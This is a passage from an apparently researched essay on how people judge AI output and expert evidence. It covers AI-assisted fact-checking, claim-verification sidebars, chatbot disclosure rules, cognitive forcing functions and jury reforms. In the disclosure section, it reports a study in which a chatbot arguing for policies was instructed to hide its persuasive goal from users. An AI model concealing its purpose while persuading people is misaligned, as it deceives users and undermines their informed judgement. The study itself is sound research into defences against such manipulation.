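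In an experiment at Google DeepMind, people also did better when given evidence than when given verdicts. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had an AI system and paid raters judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. The AI was right 87.7 per cent of the time, and the raters' majority judgement was right 80.6 per cent of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the raters were right 71.3 per cent of the time and the AI 60.5 per cent. Giving people only those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent and cut their work by 85 per cent.

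The researchers then tried ten forms of AI help on the uncertain sentences. Search results and quoted evidence raised overall accuracy to 91.3 per cent, which implies that raters got about 85 per cent of the uncertain sentences right. When the AI also displayed its verdict and confidence, raters relied on it too much. But as raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and the forms of help that steered them towards a verdict made them less accurate.

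Both experiments fit the rule that a check is worthwhile only if it takes less effort than it saves. *AI Watchdog* (2026), which is mainly about defences against manipulative chatbots, cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance on AI only when checking took less effort than doing the task unaided.

### A marker for verified claims

A reviewer without time to read even three paragraphs might rely on someone else's checking. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) introduces a sidebar that shows how many of a text's claims have support, for instance five out of five, and lists the sources. Zhang, Huang and colleagues asked 81 people to rate three short texts, on silk, matcha tea and quantum computing, from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Each person saw one text with the sidebar, one with a "Made with AI" banner and one with neither. Some of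 the texts were fluent but made up, such as a history of silk that featured a non-existent "Hua Dynasty".

| Display | Rating of false texts | Rating of true texts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6.28 | 5.78 | −0.50 |
| "Made with AI" banner | 5.04 | 6.70 | 1.66 |
| Sidebar | 3.93 | 8.08 | 4.15 |

People could not tell the true texts from the false ones without help. They could with the sidebar, but the researchers had set it by hand to be full beside every true text and empty beside every false one. The result shows that people will follow a marker that is always right, not that they read the texts more closely.

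The gap between true and false texts with a banner may come from the study's design, because the texts covered different subjects. The same banner appeared on both, so it could not have helped readers tell them apart. The false text with a banner was always the one on quantum computing, while the true ones were about silk or matcha. The only false text with a sidebar was about matcha, so subject may also explain part of the sidebar's gap.

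Zhang and colleagues also built a working version of the marker. It searches the web for each claim, gives more weight to reputable sites, and lowers the score if the model contradicts itself when asked the same question five times. They tested it on 200 AI answers, 41 of which another model had judged false. It scored a true answer above a false one 53.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. A reader who relied on this marker alone would have a d' of about 0.12. The web search alone did no better than chance, probably because many pages repeat popular misconceptions. Asking the model repeatedly worked better, at 60 per cent, but it cannot catch an error the model makes every time.

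The marker would thus be a new cue, and reviewers who relied on it would be only as accurate as the marker. The researchers worry that users will start "scanning for the green bar" instead of reading the text. Writers would then have a reason to produce pages that raise the score, and true findings too new to have many sources would look doubtful.

### Disclosing what a chatbot is for

On 2 August 2026 the European Union began to apply a rule requiring chatbot providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI. In the week before the rule took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether this knowledge protects people from persuasion. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. They took the policies and the instruction to persuade with facts from the 2025 study by Hackenburg,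 Tappin and colleagues, choosing policies on which people had been fairly easy to persuade.

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale in the group that saw no disclosure. It rose by 13.1 points in the group that saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the conversation. The label gave people little new information, since 98 per cent of those without it also knew they were talking to an AI. The last group saw the same label and read that the chatbot's goal was to change their opinion, along with its actual instructions, including one to hide this goal. Support in that group rose by only 6.3 points.

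People who knew the chatbot's purpose were mostly discounting true statements. The researchers repeated the earlier study's fact-checking procedure, which found 12,681 claims and rated 95.7 per cent of them as more accurate than not, with almost no difference between the groups.

It is reasonable to discount a one-sided case somewhat. Suppose six facts favour a policy and four count against it, and the chatbot mentions only the six. A listener who knows that it is arguing one side can guess that it has left something out, and should be less impressed than if a neutral source had listed the same six facts. But knowing the chatbot's purpose doesn't tell her whether it left out four facts or none, so she may discount a strong case as much as a weak one. To find out whether listeners do this, researchers would have to test strong and weak arguments with and without the disclosure, as Petty, Wells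 and Brock did with distraction.

The disclosure seems to have made people think more, as one would expect if it lowered their confidence and so gave them a reason to examine the message more closely. Those who saw it reported about half a point more counterarguing on a seven-point scale, and 15.5 per cent of them openly disagreed with the chatbot, compared with 7.1 per cent of those who saw no disclosure. They also stayed in the conversation slightly longer.

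People who had read the instructions rated the chatbot about 5 points colder on a 100-point scale than people who saw only the label. They also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it. A health authority with an accurate message would presumably face the same reaction. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr add that the effect may weaken as people get used to such notices, and that a dishonest campaign could misstate its purpose.

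### Deciding first, and answering for the decision

Cognitive forcing functions are designs that try to keep people from accepting advice without thinking. The simplest makes a reviewer commit to her own verdict before she sees the AI's. *AI Watchdog* reports that such designs reduce over-reliance more dependably than explanations do when people make one-off decisions. But in an experiment with 373 participants on judging whether psychiatric patients would become violent, three such designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused, particularly among people low in need for cognition, who don't enjoy thinking. These people may pause when a design makes them, but not use the pause to think. *Who Does What?* (2026), a paper on the roles that people assign to language models, cites work in which forcing functions made over-reliance worse.

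Even a diligent reviewer benefits only if her own first verdict is worth something. Let d₁ be her discrimination without help and d₂ the AI's. If they make their mistakes independently and she combines the two verdicts in the best possible way, her discrimination becomes

d' = √(d₁² + d₂²)

If the AI's d' is 1.5 and hers is 1, the combination reaches 1.8, so forming her own view is worth the time. If hers is 0.2, as it might be for someone who has never learned how concurrent programs work, the combination reaches only 1.51, so she gains almost nothing for her time. Deciding first therefore makes up for a lack of attention but not a lack of knowledge. She may also cling to a poor first verdict, as hurried people did in the studies of time pressure.

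A more specific prompt can direct attention to the weak points of a proposal. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people did writing tasks with an AI that produced a plan and a draft. Some had to answer questions about the plan before judging the draft. Asking them to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without increasing cognitive load. Asking how the result would change if one step were different worked less well, though people considered that question more helpful. Asking both kinds of question had no clear benefit and may have done harm.

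In an earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, which Ghosh and colleagues describe, the designs that reduced over-reliance the most were also often the ones that people found frustrating or cumbersome. A company that picks its review tools by asking reviewers what they like might therefore drop the most effective ones.

Most of these experiments report only over-reliance, which would also fall if people distrusted AI advice in general. Evidence that people and AI together became more accurate is more convincing, and *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) provides some. It argues that people follow wrong advice partly because the usual arrangement gives them little reason to think for themselves. Changing the incentives reduced over-reliance and improved the joint performance of people and AI.

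Having to answer to someone else is another incentive. In 2000 Linda Skitka and colleagues reported that people who were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance in a simulated flight task followed fewer wrong instructions from an automated aid and missed fewer events that the aid had failed to report. General distrust of the aid could explain the first result, but people can catch events the aid misses only by watching the other instruments. Those instruments were easy to read, however. The audience matters too. Philip Tetlock found in the 1980s that people thought in more complex ways when they had to justify their views to someone whose opinion they did not know. When they knew the opinion, they tended to move towards it. A code reviewer who must explain her approvals to a manager known to want fast releases may learn to approve faster.

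Warning people in advance that errors exist is the easiest remedy, but it seems to do little because it doesn't help them find the errors. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Spearing and colleagues in which warnings about AI's fallibility lowered people's general trust in the system but did not make them rely less on particular misleading articles.

### What helps a jury

Courts cannot let jurors look up the evidence or reread the testimony at home, so court reforms change how the trial runs. Hans (2025), in *Juries Judging Science*, reviews the research, including a mock trial that she and her colleagues ran on DNA from hairs found in a suspect's sweatshirt. Jurors watched a one-hour video in which two experts disagreed. The researchers varied whether jurors could take notes, question the experts, use a notebook with the experts' slides and a glossary, or follow a checklist for reaching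 a decision. Psychologist Margaret Kovera covers cross-examination and opposing experts in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*.

| Reform | What it supplies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Taking notes | Attention | No gain in the mock DNA trial, though other studies often found one |
| Questions to experts | Knowledge | No gain in the mock DNA trial, though other studies often found one |
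| Notebook with slides and glossary | Knowledge, attention | Better understanding in the mock DNA trial |
| Checklist | Attention | Better understanding in the mock DNA trial |
| Video tutorial on patents | Knowledge | Large rise in knowledge in a small study |
| Cross-examination | Knowledge | Helped jurors notice a missing control group, but not an invalid or unreliable measure |
| Opposing expert | Knowledge | Usually more doubt about both experts, whatever the quality of the research |

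Note-taking may have failed because an hour of testimony is easy enough to remember, and it could matter more in a three-week trial. The checklist may have helped jurors combine separate claims into an overall view, which Albarracin and Wyer's distracted readers failed to do.

In Arizona, where jurors may question witnesses, researchers studied 50 real civil trials in which jurors asked experts 257 questions. Only 5.8 per cent of the questions concerned credentials or experience, and a third concerned causation. The questions suggest careful thought about the arguments, in contrast to the reliance on credentials in the PCB trial. But the jurors who write questions may be the ones who follow the testimony best, and the study could not show whether the answers led to better verdicts.

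The opposing expert is the clearest case of a remedy that can change acceptance bias without making people better at judging quality. When Levett and Kovera added one to a mock trial, jurors became more sceptical of the first expert even if his research was sound. Jurors could tell good research from bad to some extent, but the second expert improved this ability only when using a visual demonstration to take them through the flaws and explain why they undermined the conclusions. Hearing that another expert disagrees is evidently not enough to help jurors who have missed a design flaw.

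Other studies have found that opposing experts can be effective, but they measure effectiveness differently, by how much jurors discount the evidence being challenged. In one study, a defence expert cancelled out the prosecution's fingerprint evidence by testifying that the print was too poor to judge or that it excluded the defendant. Testimony about the error rates of fingerprint analysis worked less well. Jurors should discount a match that is wrong, but discounting a sound one discards good evidence.

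Cross-examination and opposing experts also require a lawyer who can recognise the flaw. Kovera and colleagues gave lawyers descriptions of research that was either sound or seriously flawed, and 95 per cent said they would ask the judge to exclude it, whatever its quality. Judges were no better at telling the two apart when deciding whether to admit the research. Hans's review reports that judges in a classic study agreed with the jury's verdict in 78 per cent of trials and disagreed no more often in complex cases. The judges' difficulty in spotting flawed research makes this agreement less reassuring, because judges and jurors who miss the same flaws can agree and both be wrong.

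A tutorial gives jurors knowledge before they need it, but it may reflect its author's point of view. The patent video in the table came from the US courts' research centre and explained how patents work, not the science in any particular case. Some patent lawyers objected that it took the patent office's view and could bias jurors. For a juror who knows nothing about patents, the tutorial would be an authoritative source that she cannot check.

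Courts could instead choose jurors who already have the knowledge, as English and American courts once did with special juries. Hans and Michael Saks advise against this. People with more education understand scientific evidence better, but in a study on climate change, the more scientifically literate participants were also more biased in judging the evidence. Mixed juries also tend to deliberate better. In the mock DNA trial, the jurors with the least formal education understood the evidence least at first and gained the most from deliberating, which suggests that jurors can share knowledge without a court selecting for it.
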